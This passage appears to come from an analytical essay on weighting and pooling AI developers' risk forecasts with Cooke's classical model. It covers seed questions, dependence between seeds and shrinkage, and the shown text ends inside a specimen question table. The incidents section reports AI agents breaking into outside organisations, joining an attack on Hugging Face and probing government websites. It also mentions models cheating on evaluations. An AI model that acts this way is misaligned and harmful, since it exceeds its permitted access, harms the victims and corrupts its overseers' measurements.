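Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of combining a panel's estimates into one number. The simplest is to average the experts' medians. The second is to pool their whole distributions with equal weights and take the median of the pool. The third does the same with item weights, a form of performance weights.

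In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their median estimates was 533, but the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average of medians, but they have much less effect on the median of a pooled distribution.

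Across 570 predictions, the average of medians had an error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool. Cooke and colleagues describe these as improvements of 65% and 46%, although the errors fell by 39% and 32%. Their 2019 draft, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, gives improvements of 43% from averaging medians with performance weights and 29% from pooling distributions with equal weights. The published paper replaced the 29% with 46%.

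Both published percentages use the average of medians as their baseline, so neither measures the effect of performance weights alone. Dividing 1.65 by 1.46 gives 1.13, so moving from the equally weighted pool to the performance-weighted pool reduced the typical error by only about 12%. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and pooling them, which requires no seeds. Cooke and colleagues do not describe holding back any questions for this comparison, so some of the 12% may come from fitting the weights to the same answers. A simple count also shows a small difference, with 94 of 569 predictions falling within 10% of the true value under performance weights and 81 under equal weights.

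Other averages make the gap look larger. In *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), Cooke reports mean errors of 2.2 times the true value for performance weights, 3.8 times for equal weights and 1,472 times for the average of medians. A few very large errors dominate these means. He finds that experts' errors have "fat tails", meaning that very large values occur often enough to keep the average from settling down. His simulations in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026) also show that such averages may not converge. The ratios from the 570 predictions are therefore a better guide than the comparison between 2.2 and 3.8, because extreme values affect those ratios less.

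### Can a few seeds tell good experts from lucky ones?

According to Williams and colleagues, Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that setting weights introduces uncertainty that equal weighting avoids. They also said that ten seed questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgments.

Cooke's side can answer that differences within real panels are usually much larger. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was on average 890,000 times the worst expert's. This ratio overstates the difference in skill, but it means a short test can identify someone who is badly overconfident. Such a test does not help with closer cases, such as developers A and C in the earlier example.

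Wilson, and separately Winkler and colleagues, asked whether such differences are lasting traits. An expert might have scored badly because of tiredness, distraction or an unlucky selection of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the panel's answers to each seed question among imaginary experts, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of different people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If performance were only luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones.

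The real experts' average calibration score was above the shuffled panels' 95th percentile in 20 studies, whereas luck alone would produce two or three. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the panels. In the rest, some experts were better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least on a single questionnaire.

They treat this as evidence against equal weighting, reasoning that equal weights could be as good as performance weights only if the experts did not differ. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ even when there are too few seed questions to show reliably who is better, and guessing wrong harms the combined estimate.

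Suppose two forecasters make unbiased, independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give the pooled estimate an error variance of 0.6² × 1 + 0.4² × 1.5 = 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, which is only slightly worse. But if an unlucky set of seed questions reverses the weights, the variance rises to 0.70. That is 0.075 worse than equal weights, while the right weights are only 0.025 better. Weighting therefore reduces the error variance on average only if the analyst identifies the better forecaster more than 75% of the time.

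This threshold is 75% whatever the two variances are, but it is easier to reach when they differ more. With variances of 1 and 9, a few seed questions will usually show which forecaster is better, and the right weights cut the error variance from 2.5 to 0.9. When the forecasters are nearly equal, the worse one often scores better on the seed questions.

### Where plain averages hold up

*Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, by Huang, Broomell and Golman, cites work from other fields, going back to the 1970s, in which a plain average often matched or beat weights fitted by regression. Fitted weights vary with the sample, and the error this adds can outweigh the benefit of knowing who has done better in the past. Huang and colleagues still think a plain average can be improved on, for instance by averaging only a selected group.

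Economic forecasting also shows how few forecasters a plain average needs. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied averages of forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, they report that five to ten forecasters were enough to get most of the benefit of averaging, for both growth and inflation. A simple model shows why. If *N* forecasters all have error variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

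σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*]

Averaging can't remove the shared part, ρσ². It removes a fraction 1 − 1/*N* of the rest, which is 80% with five forecasters and 90% with ten. In this model, no weights do better than equal weights, because all the forecasters are equally accurate.

Forecasts of political events give stronger support to selection by record. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that small elite crowds were more accurate than large ones, both in prediction markets and in polls that combine forecasts. Colson and Cooke point out that the Good Judgment Project, which identified the superforecasters in a multi-year tournament, in effect gave zero weight to 98% of its participants. But that project had thousands of people to choose from. There are few AI developers, and excluding the worst of three would leave only two estimates to combine.

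Smaller tests outside Cooke's collection don't show that one method is always best. Hemming and colleagues applied Cooke's weights to 58 experts' predictions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. They found that the weights could improve the predictions but were not guaranteed to. Williams and colleagues compared equal weights, Cooke's weights and the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) in planning one clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease. In SHELF, the experts discuss their separate estimates and then agree on what an impartial observer would believe. All three methods beat the individual experts, and SHELF did best.

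The experts in all these panels were individuals, so the results apply to companies only by analogy. The averaging formula does apply to companies if their errors meet its assumptions. If three developers are equally accurate, a plain average removes two-thirds of the error variance they do not share, while a cut-off that gives all the weight to one of them removes none of it.

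## How many seed questions are needed, and what if they move together?

Ten or twenty seed questions are enough to identify an expert whose ranges are far too narrow, but too few to rank experts of similar skill. Even that assumes the questions are independent. Questions about AI progress probably aren't, because one common cause can move many of the answers. When that happens, twenty questions may provide no more information than ten independent ones, and the classical model scores experts too harshly.

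### What 10 or 20 questions can show

Suppose several experts all present their ranges as 90% ranges, but only some of them are right to. A simple test flags anyone whose ranges miss the truth unusually often. If the questions are independent, these are the chances of being flagged:

| Share of true values the ranges really contain | 10 seeds, flagged at 3 misses | 20 seeds, flagged at 5 misses | 50 seeds, flagged at 9 misses |
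|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (well calibrated) | 7% | 4% | 6% |
| 80% | 32% | 37% | 69% |
| 70% | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | over 99% |

Ten seed questions are enough to identify nearly every expert whose ranges contain the truth only half the time. But they miss two-thirds of those whose ranges contain it 80% of the time, and using 20 hardly helps.

The classical model's calibration score uses four bins, so it also detects medians that are too high or too low, but it has similar limits. Calleo simulated experts answering 30 independent seeds. The score fell below 0.05 for 65% of the experts whose ranges were about two-thirds as wide as they should have been, but for only 23% of those whose ranges were four-fifths of the right width.

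Comparing two experts takes more data than testing one, because both results contain chance. To tell 90% coverage from 80% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula gives

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 196

seeds for each expert. Bolger and Rowe's figure of 1,546 judgments is higher still. The exact number depends on how one measures calibration, but either figure is far beyond what any panel could answer. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, experts answered between 7 and 17 seeds, and 17 of the studies used exactly ten. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count 6,508 seed answers from 516 experts in 49 studies, or about 13 each.

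Cooke (2015), replying to Bolger and Rowe in a paper also titled *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, objects that their evaluation did not use the large public record of expert performance. In that record, short tests produce useful weights on average, but any one panel's weights may still be wrong.

The evidence also gives little guidance on how many seeds to use. Colson and Cooke found a correlation of only 0.01 between the number of seeds in a study and the advantage of performance weights on held-back questions. The studies they compared covered a narrow range of seed numbers and differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that extra seeds don't matter. They also note that removing a single seed from a study can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. According to Williams and colleagues, Clemen thought the model probably needs more than ten seeds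 to perform well. But each seed takes up the experts' time, and tired experts may answer carelessly.

### When one surprise moves many answers

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% range for tomorrow's rainfall in each of 20 neighbouring towns, and a storm brings rainfall above her range in every town. Her ranges may still have been exactly right, since they allowed a 5% chance of rain that heavy. But the calibration score is practically zero because it is calculated as if the 20 misses were independent.

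If the towns always moved in perfect step, all 20 true values would land in the same bin every time, so she would score badly even on an ordinary day. If they landed in one of the two inner bins, *T* would be 40 × ln(1/0.45) = 31.9, and her calibration score would be about one in two million.

Calibration concerns each question taken alone, but the model's test also requires the results to be independent across questions. Calleo shows that even an ideal expert, who draws the right conclusion from everything she has observed, will usually have errors that move together, because whatever she doesn't know about the storm affects all her answers.

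The design effect measures how much this matters. It is the factor by which dependence reduces the number of seeds that count as independent:

effective number of seeds = *N* / design effect

Calleo derives it from the correlations between seeds. The correlation here is between how far the true values land from the expert's medians, measured against the expert's own uncertainty. If every pair of seeds has the same correlation ρ, the formula becomes approximately

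design effect ≈ 1 + (*N* − 1) × (0.27ρ + 0.21ρ² + 0.15ρ³ + …)

With 20 seeds, a correlation of 0.17 gives a design effect of 2, which leaves ten effective seeds. A correlation of 0.25 leaves fewer than eight. The loss would be greater if the score used exact distances, where the design effect is 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ. Sorting the answers into four bins reduces the loss because it discards some of the shared movement along with the detail.

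Asking more questions of the same kind soon stops helping. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least ρmin, the effective number stays below 3.684/ρmin, however many questions the analyst asks. This limit is about 15 for a minimum correlation of 0.25 and about 7 for 0.5.

In fact, more questions make the unadjusted score worse. Calleo simulated panels of six calibrated experts, placing the seeds at random on a square so that nearby seeds had higher correlations. A valid test should give about 5% of such experts a score below 0.05, and with independent seeds the share was between 3% and 6%. With the strongest dependence in the simulations, it was much higher:

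| Seeds | Effective number of seeds | Calibrated experts with a score below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 14% |
| 20 | 9 | 25% |
| 30 | 10 | 39% |
| 50 | 11 | 57% |
| 100 | 13 | 68% |

Going from 20 seeds to 100 adds only about four effective seeds, but *T* is calculated as if all 80 extra answers were independent. The 68% figure applies to a test much longer than any developer is likely to take. With 10 or 20 seeds and fairly strong dependence, between a tenth and a quarter of calibrated experts fail.

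### Dependence in real panels

Calleo estimated the dependence in three published studies whose seed questions covered the same kinds of quantity in different regions and periods. In a study of political violence, for example, eight of the 21 seed questions were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each for a different part of the world.

| Study | Seeds | Effective number, main estimate | Range under other assumptions |
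|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 8 to 15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 10 to 15 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 | 8 to 14 |

The ranges are wide because the data come from a single set of outcomes. If every true value is higher than the experts expected, the experts may share a bias, or one unusual event may have affected all the values. Either explanation would produce the same answers. Calleo's estimator ignores any constant shift so that it doesn't excuse biased experts, but it then needs an assumption about how far the dependence extends, and that assumption partly determined the result in all three studies.

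Allowing for dependence between questions did not make the panels well calibrated. In the political violence study, all 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001 before the correction, and only one came near 0.05 after it. In the oil study, the correction raised the best expert's score from 0.011 to 0.107 and a second expert's weight from zero to 16.5% of the total. The best expert's corrected score stayed above 0.05 under every assumption tried, but the second expert lost that weight under some of them.

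Calleo also tested how much dependence could matter across 45 studies with 453 experts, this time by assuming a design effect for each study. The share of experts scoring below 0.05 fell from 75% without any adjustment to 53% with a design effect of 2. Shared surprises could therefore explain part of the poor calibration found among experts in Cooke's studies, though probably not most of it. The weights changed less than the scores because the best-calibrated expert usually stayed the best. Even so, a design effect of 2 shifted more than 5% of the total weight in 44% of the studies and changed which expert had the most weight in 9%.

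Dependence between seed questions also affects out-of-sample tests of performance weights. When researchers split related seeds at random, the same surprise affects both the questions that set the weights and those that test them. An expert whose estimates happened to lean in the direction of that surprise does well on both. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds on the same side of the split, which would test whether the expert's skill extends to a different surprise.

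### Seed questions that share the pace of AI progress

Benchmark scores are an obvious source of seed questions for AI developers, but a better training method or a larger model tends to raise most of them together, across coding, mathematics and science. If AI progresses faster than a developer expected, many of the developer's ranges will be too low at the same time, as forecasters' ranges for AI progress often have been.

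Developer B in the original example had six of 20 true values above its 95% quantiles. If all six were benchmark scores that jumped because of the same advance, B had made something closer to one mistake than six. Suppose the design effect is 2, slightly above Calleo's main estimates for political violence (1.9) and oil (1.8). Dividing each developer's *T* by 2 gives new calibration scores:

| Developer | *T* | Calibration score | *T* / 2 | Corrected score | New weight |
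|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 50% |
| B | 17.12 | 0.0007 | 8.56 | 0.036 | 4% |
| C | 3.96 | 0.27 | 1.98 | 0.58 | 46% |

B's score is about fifty times as high as before. B still gets only 4% of the weight, but its estimate of catastrophe is 10%, so the pool rises from 0.79% to about 1.4%. This increase comes entirely from a change in how much evidence the analyst thinks the 20 questions contain, since the developers' answers are the same.

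The correction can lower the estimate of risk as well as raise it. If A and B swap their estimates of catastrophe, the correction lowers the pooled estimate from 7.4% to 5.9%. In both versions, the pooled estimate moves towards the equal-weight figure of 4.1%, because weaker evidence about who forecasts better justifies smaller differences in weight.

A cut-off makes the result more sensitive to the assumed design effect. With a cut-off of 0.05, B's 0.036 still counts as zero and the pooled estimate is about 1.1%. But if the design effect were 2.2 instead of 2, B would pass the cut-off and the pooled estimate would be about 1.6%. Calleo's estimates of the design effect for the political violence study ran from 1.4 to 2.6 depending on the assumptions, so an analyst could not use data like these to defend a choice between 2 and 2.2.

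Shared surprises also affect which developer ranks first. Suppose progress is faster than all three expected. The developer with the highest medians will tend to score best, whether it understood the field better or always predicts fast progress. If progress slows the following year, the ranking may reverse. Twenty seeds that resolve in the same year can't show which explanation is right, because on this point they provide little more evidence than one question would.

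### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to choose seeds with different drivers. Suppose two seeds with the same driver have a correlation of 0.5 and seeds with different drivers are uncorrelated. By Calleo's formula, 20 seeds that share one driver are equivalent to four independent seeds. If the 20 are split into four groups of five, with a different driver for each group, they are equivalent to 11. If they are split into ten pairs, with a different driver for each pair, they are equivalent to between 16 and 17. Spreading the questions over several years would also help, because a year of unusually fast progress would affect only some of them.

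Spreading out the seed questions makes them less relevant and means waiting longer for answers. Seeds about electricity prices or court rulings may be nearly independent of benchmark scores, but they have less to do with whether an AI system will cause a catastrophe. Questions spread over five years can't inform a decision due next spring. No formula determines how much relevance the analyst should give up to get more independent evidence.

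Another remedy is to correct the scores, as in the table above. Excalibur, the standard software for the classical model, has a setting called "calibration power" that does the same arithmetic. Cooke and Goossens discouraged analysts from using it to steer results, and nobody had given a statistical reason for choosing one value over another until Calleo's paper, which provides a way to estimate the value from the seeds. Someone has to record what each seed measures, for which region and which period, but this takes almost no effort if the analyst does it when writing the questions.

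Correcting the score for dependence between seeds makes it detect fewer overconfident experts. In the simulations with 30 seeds and fairly strong dependence, the corrected score detected 34% of the experts whose ranges were two-thirds of the right width, compared with 65% when the seeds were independent. The uncorrected score flagged more of these experts, but it also flagged 28% of the calibrated ones.

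The correction did not improve the combined forecasts either. In simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seeds, corrected weights did about as well as uncorrected ones on new questions, or slightly worse. Uncorrected scores penalized every expert too heavily, but they penalized miscalibrated experts most, and every panel included good experts who received the weight instead. Calleo concludes that a valid measure of the evidence is not necessarily the best rule for setting weights. A panel of AI developers may not include a good expert, so these simulations offer only limited reassurance.

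A simpler remedy needs no estimate of dependence. The analyst can move every weight part of the way back to equality, which statisticians call shrinkage:

new weight = (1 − λ) × performance weight + λ × equal weight

With λ = ½ in the original example, the weights become 50% for A, 17% for B and 33% for C, and the pooled estimate is about 2.4%, halfway between 0.79% and 4.1%.

The earlier example of two unequal forecasters shows the case for shrinkage. Equal weights gave an error variance of 0.625. Weights of 60% and 40% gave 0.60 if the analyst gave the better forecaster more weight, and 0.70 if not. Moving halfway from equal weights, to 55% and 45%, gives 0.606 or 0.656, which keeps three-quarters of the possible gain and cuts the possible loss by more than half. To beat equal weights on average, the analyst now has to identify the better forecaster more than 62.5% of the time, instead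 of more than 75%.

The disadvantage is that shrinkage protects bad forecasters as well as unlucky ones. B, whose ranges did very badly, now contributes 1.7 of the pool's 2.4 percentage points. The choice of one half is also arbitrary. A long and varied set of seeds would justify a smaller λ, a short set of benchmark questions would justify a larger one, and the parties would have to fix the value in advance.

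| Method | A | B | C | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance weights | 67% | 0.1% | 32% | 0.79% |
| Corrected for a design effect of 2 | 50% | 4% | 46% | 1.4% |
| Performance weights, halfway to equal | 50% | 17% | 33% | 2.4% |
| Corrected, then halfway to equal | 42% | 19% | 40% | 2.7% |
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.1% |

### Panels of three to six developers

Few companies develop the most capable AI systems, so a panel might have three to six members. With so few, performance weighting can easily give one member all the weight. Ten of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies had four to six experts. In five of those, the performance-weighted pool had the same scores as the best single expert, which is what happens when that expert has all the weight.

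On held-back seeds, performance weights beat equal weights in nine of the ten small panels and almost tied in the tenth. Across all 33 studies, the advantage of performance weights had no clear relation to the number of experts. But these comparisons use the combined score, so they provide little evidence about pooling single probabilities of catastrophe.

The choice of cut-off is one cause of the concentration. In Calleo's simulated panels of eight, choosing the cut-off that gave the best-scoring pool concentrated the weight on the equivalent of only 1.2 to 1.5 experts. On new questions, those pools did at most about 6% better than equal weights and sometimes slightly worse. Weights proportional to the scores, with no cut-off, spread over about three to five experts and did roughly 15 to 20% better. If the same holds for developers, an analyst with a small panel should keep everyone in and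 weight them in proportion to their scores. However, this gives up Cooke's long-run guarantee of honesty, which depends on a cut-off.

A small panel is also more sensitive to who takes part. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Robustness and Discrepancy Analysis in Expert Judgment Studies*, de Nooy (2025) removed one expert at a time from each of 49 studies and recalculated the pools' calibration scores. With performance weights, the scores hardly changed in panels of 21 or more experts but often changed a good deal in smaller ones. De Nooy also removed one seed question at a time. Having more seeds made the scores steadier for item weights, but global weights showed no clear trend.

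A stable score can also hide dependence on one person. If one expert has all the weight, removing anyone else usually changes the score little, but removing that expert shifts all the weight to others. That is one of 20 possible removals in a panel of 20, but one of three in a panel of three.

This matters for the three developers because a company can decline to take part. If the other scores stay the same, the performance-weighted estimate of 0.79% rises to 2.0% when A leaves, falls to 0.2% when C leaves and barely moves when B leaves. Equal weights give 6%, 5.1% and 1.1% for the same departures, in the same order, and halfway weights give 4.0%, 2.7% and 0.9%. The highest result is about nine times the lowest with performance weights, between five and six times with equal weights and a little over four times with halfway weights.

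## What could developers be asked that can be checked within months?

AI developers could forecast how one another's models will do on outside tests, how close those models will come to fixed danger levels, and how many safety incidents will become public. Most of these questions can be resolved within six months. Good questions are hard to write because the companies control much of the evidence. They choose when to release a model and when to disclose an incident, and they define their own risk levels.

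### Choosing seeds that resemble the target

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by subject and by timing. In a prediction, the true value becomes available only after the experts have answered. In a retrodiction, somebody already has the value but the experts do not.

| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject as the target | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Adjacent subject | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

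In one of their examples, the target question is what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. The seed questions are about the shares in earlier years, which an official report will publish a month after the experts answer. Sometimes there are no data on the target's own subject. When a parasite was found in a species of oyster for the first time, analysts asked about the same parasite in another species and a related parasite in the first.

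There is no data on AI catastrophe, so the seed questions used to score developers can only cover related subjects. Questions about AI systems that act outside their instructions are fairly close to the target, and questions about mathematics scores are further away. A retrodiction, which is a question whose answer already exists, could use test results that an outside evaluator has finished but not published. Hanea and Nane want a facilitator present, at least by video, when experts answer retrodictions remotely. Predictions don't need this supervision, so they suit a company whose staff can look up almost anything.

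Two studies support Hanea and Nane's rule that seed questions should have the same format as the target question. In these studies, experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other.

To match the form of a catastrophe estimate, the questions would have to be yes-or-no, and an analyst would need many more of them than quantile questions. The analyst could get more answers from one result by asking for the probabilities that a model will take more than 5, more than 20 and more than 100 unauthorised actions in 1,000 test runs. Exceeding the highest threshold can be unlikely enough that developers have to choose between 1% and 3%, as they do with catastrophe. However, one test result settles all three answers, so they provide much less evidence than answers to three separate questions would.

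Questions answered with quantiles fit the classical model better, but they need quantities that can take many values. In Hanea and Nane's example, an expert's best guess is that one coral reef out of ten will become diseased. The only lower count is zero, and giving zero as the 5% quantile implies a 5% chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. A count of breaches by a single developer's models would cause the same problem, as would a test on which models already score 98%, where a forecaster is tempted to give 100% as the upper quantile.

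### Capabilities: scores and task lengths

The best public example of carefully worded questions is a survey that asked 421 people, around the start of 2025, to forecast AI progress by the end of that year. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe the rules in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, only a model's first attempt counted, which excluded a reported score of 71.7% that used the best of five attempts. For the security test Cybench, the organisers fixed the question to the 40 tasks in the original 2024 version, in case the test's makers changed them later.

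Even so, several answers needed a judgement call. The question about RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research skills, covered seven tasks, but the score used to settle it covered only five. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* first gave the best result on OSWorld, a test of computer use, as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. If a developer had put its 95th percentile at 70%, the correction would have changed its forecast from a hit to a miss. The organisers had also told respondents that the best Cybench score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45%.

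A flawed test can make a reasonable forecast look wrong. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the best score was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the gap, since other analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10% and the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI then audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model that solved every problem correctly could still lose up to 16 percentage points. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise scores.

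Task length is another common measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. In June 2026 its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

Suppose developer A, from the earlier example, had answered this question with 8, 20 and 60 hours as its 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The value of 11.3 falls between 8 and 20, but the other two values are above 60. If the ruling moves one of A's 20 true values from the second bin to the top one, A's bins hold 1, 7, 9 and 3, and its calibration score drops from 0.83 to 0.38. If nothing else changes, A's weight falls from 67% to 49%, and the pooled estimate of catastrophe rises from 0.79% to 1.1%. The question therefore has to specify,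 before anyone runs the test, how to count cheating.

Forecasts can be just as ambiguous. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, included a graph of expected task lengths that contained an error. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as the underlying model's central path, but 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph. Developers should submit their forecasts as numbers, so that nobody has to decide later whether the model or the graph was the forecast.

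### Thresholds: whether a model reaches a named risk level

Questions about dangerous capability levels are more closely related to catastrophe than questions about most test scores. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies, nine of which define capability levels that would pose severe risks. A seed question could ask when a developer will announce that a model has reached one of these levels.

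The levels differ between companies, even for the same danger, so three companies could agree on every test result for a model and still classify it differently. In the policies METR compared, OpenAI's "High" level for biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's nearest level requires that it significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain weapons and deploy them. Google DeepMind's level concerns the extra expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

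Companies also change their levels. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would rate a model "High" on persuasion by the end of the year, and the median forecast was 40%. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, so the question was never resolved. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. It later introduced risk tiers for "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says shows how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the EU. Using the new tiers to settle the old question would require someone to decide that "persuasion" and "harmful manipulation" mean the same thing.

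The question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks received two conflicting rulings because of the same change. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that the question would resolve as ambiguous, because OpenAI now tracked those risks differently. Epoch AI later counted it as a "yes". A forecaster who had said 10% would get no score under the first ruling and a Brier score of 0.81 under the second, close to the worst possible.

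One remedy is to copy the definition into the question and have outside specialists apply it, even if the company later changes its policy. This also stops a developer from making its own forecast come true with an announcement. The specialists may be wrong, but they would judge every model by the same definition. Whoever judges the answers should not also be competing. Eli Lifland, who was in charge of resolution and scoring for the 2025 survey, kept his name off the leaderboard, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

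### Incidents: when they happen and when anyone finds out

Seed questions about incidents are the closest to catastrophe, but events in 2026 show how hard incidents are to count. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Suppose an analyst had asked in March how many organisations Anthropic's models would break into by the end of June. The public answer would have been zero on 1 July and higher by the end of that month. A developer that had forecast zero would have gained weight for a few weeks because the break-ins had not yet been disclosed.

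Identifying the attacker can also take time. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. An analyst who settled questions on 17 July would have recorded a breach without knowing who was responsible.

Questions also need to specify what to count. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. This could be counted as one incident, one victim or 700 misbehaving agents, and a forecast could be right by one measure and badly wrong by another. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. Probing a site is unauthorised but may not be a breach, so if a question refers only to an "incident",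 whoever resolves it must decide whether probing counts.

An analyst can ask about incidents disclosed during a period instead of incidents that occurred in it. This gives a definite answer on a fixed date, but the answer depends partly on how open the companies are. Outside evaluators avoid this problem by running every model through the same tests and counting unauthorised actions. Those counts are available on time and include minor cases, though a model may behave differently in a test than in actual use.

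### What the law already provides

The EU already asks some developers for forecasts. The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its *Safety & Security Chapter* must define tiers of risk and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. When the chapter's chairs drafted it, they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to face these obligations.

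The classical model can score a probability distribution over dates, but these forecasts have drawbacks as seeds. They concern the company's own models and tiers, and they may take years to settle. Suppose a company's three quantiles are March 2027, January 2028 and January 2030. If it has not exceeded the tier by June 2027, the analyst knows only that the true date is not in the lowest bin. An outside scorer may also never see the dates, because companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information.

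The Code also lets companies use joint forecasts. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the Commission's taskforce of signatories has discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry view. A combined forecast may help a regulator plan, but each company would have to submit its own dates before seeing the others'. Otherwise their records will look alike and nobody can tell which of them forecasts well.

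For incidents, the Code sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models:

| What the model led to | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
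| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's role. If it first learns in July about a breach in April, the report is due in July, so the analyst still has to choose between the two dates. A company may also combine several similar incidents in one report, so there can be fewer reports than incidents. It has to report near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, only as patterns it can reasonably connect to an actual incident. Near misses would still make useful seeds because they are probably more common.

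California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the website TensorFeed, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which has its own incident reporting rules, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law gives outside analysts a list of incidents to score forecasts against. A regulator could score the developers itself, or publish quarterly incident totals without naming developers. It would have to publish a separate total for each law, because the laws may define a reportable incident differently.

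### Judgment or access?

The 2025 survey also shows how much inside information can help a forecaster. When it opened on 30 November 2024, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 2%. Three weeks later OpenAI announced its o3 model, whose score the organisers put at 24%. That was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who had answered before the announcement. Anyone at OpenAI who had seen o3's results could have beaten those forecasters without being a better judge of AI progress. OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of the problems and solutions.

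In the classical model, access raises the information score most directly. An outsider who gives honest, wide ranges can be as well calibrated as an insider, but the insider can give narrower ranges. If a developer with an information score of 0.8 uses inside knowledge to cut its inner bins to a quarter of their width, its score rises to about 2.0. If its calibration stays the same, its weight before normalising is then 2.5 times as large.

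A company that has tested a more capable model may have seen catastrophic dangers that its competitors have not. That evidence should affect the company's estimate of the risk, and ideally the company would show it to others. But giving the company's estimates more weight because it knows its own test scores would also give more weight to its opinions about dangers on which it has no special information.

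Asking before a training run reduces the problem, because the company then has results from smaller experiments but none from the model itself. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, proposes that companies state at that stage how capable they expect the model to be and whether they expect it to approach a risk threshold. Others could compare the forecast with the planned computing power and data, then check it once training ends. Belfield argues that companies should already have such predictions if they are keeping their safety commitments. Meta, for example, says in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* that it outlines the capabilities it anticipates for each frontier model and compares them with similar models, its own and others'. These forecasts could reveal costs and release plans to competitors, so a company might share them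 only with a government.

Developers could also be asked to forecast the results of their rivals' models but not their own. Developer A would then have to reason about B's and C's models from public evidence and general understanding, as it does about most of the routes to catastrophe. Every developer has to answer the same number of seed questions, since calibration scores based on different numbers of questions are not directly comparable. The questions won't be equally hard, though. If C is unusually secretive, A and B must give wide ranges for C's models, while C answers only about more open companies. C's information score will then be higher for reasons unrelated to judgment.

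### A specimen set of ten questions

For each question in this set, three developers submit their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles by 1 December 2026, and the answers are known by 30 April 2027. Every answer is a number, and the wording and tests for each question are set in advance. "Strongest model" means the strongest one publicly available on 1 March 2027.

| | Question | Asked about | Who settles it |
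|---|---|---|---|
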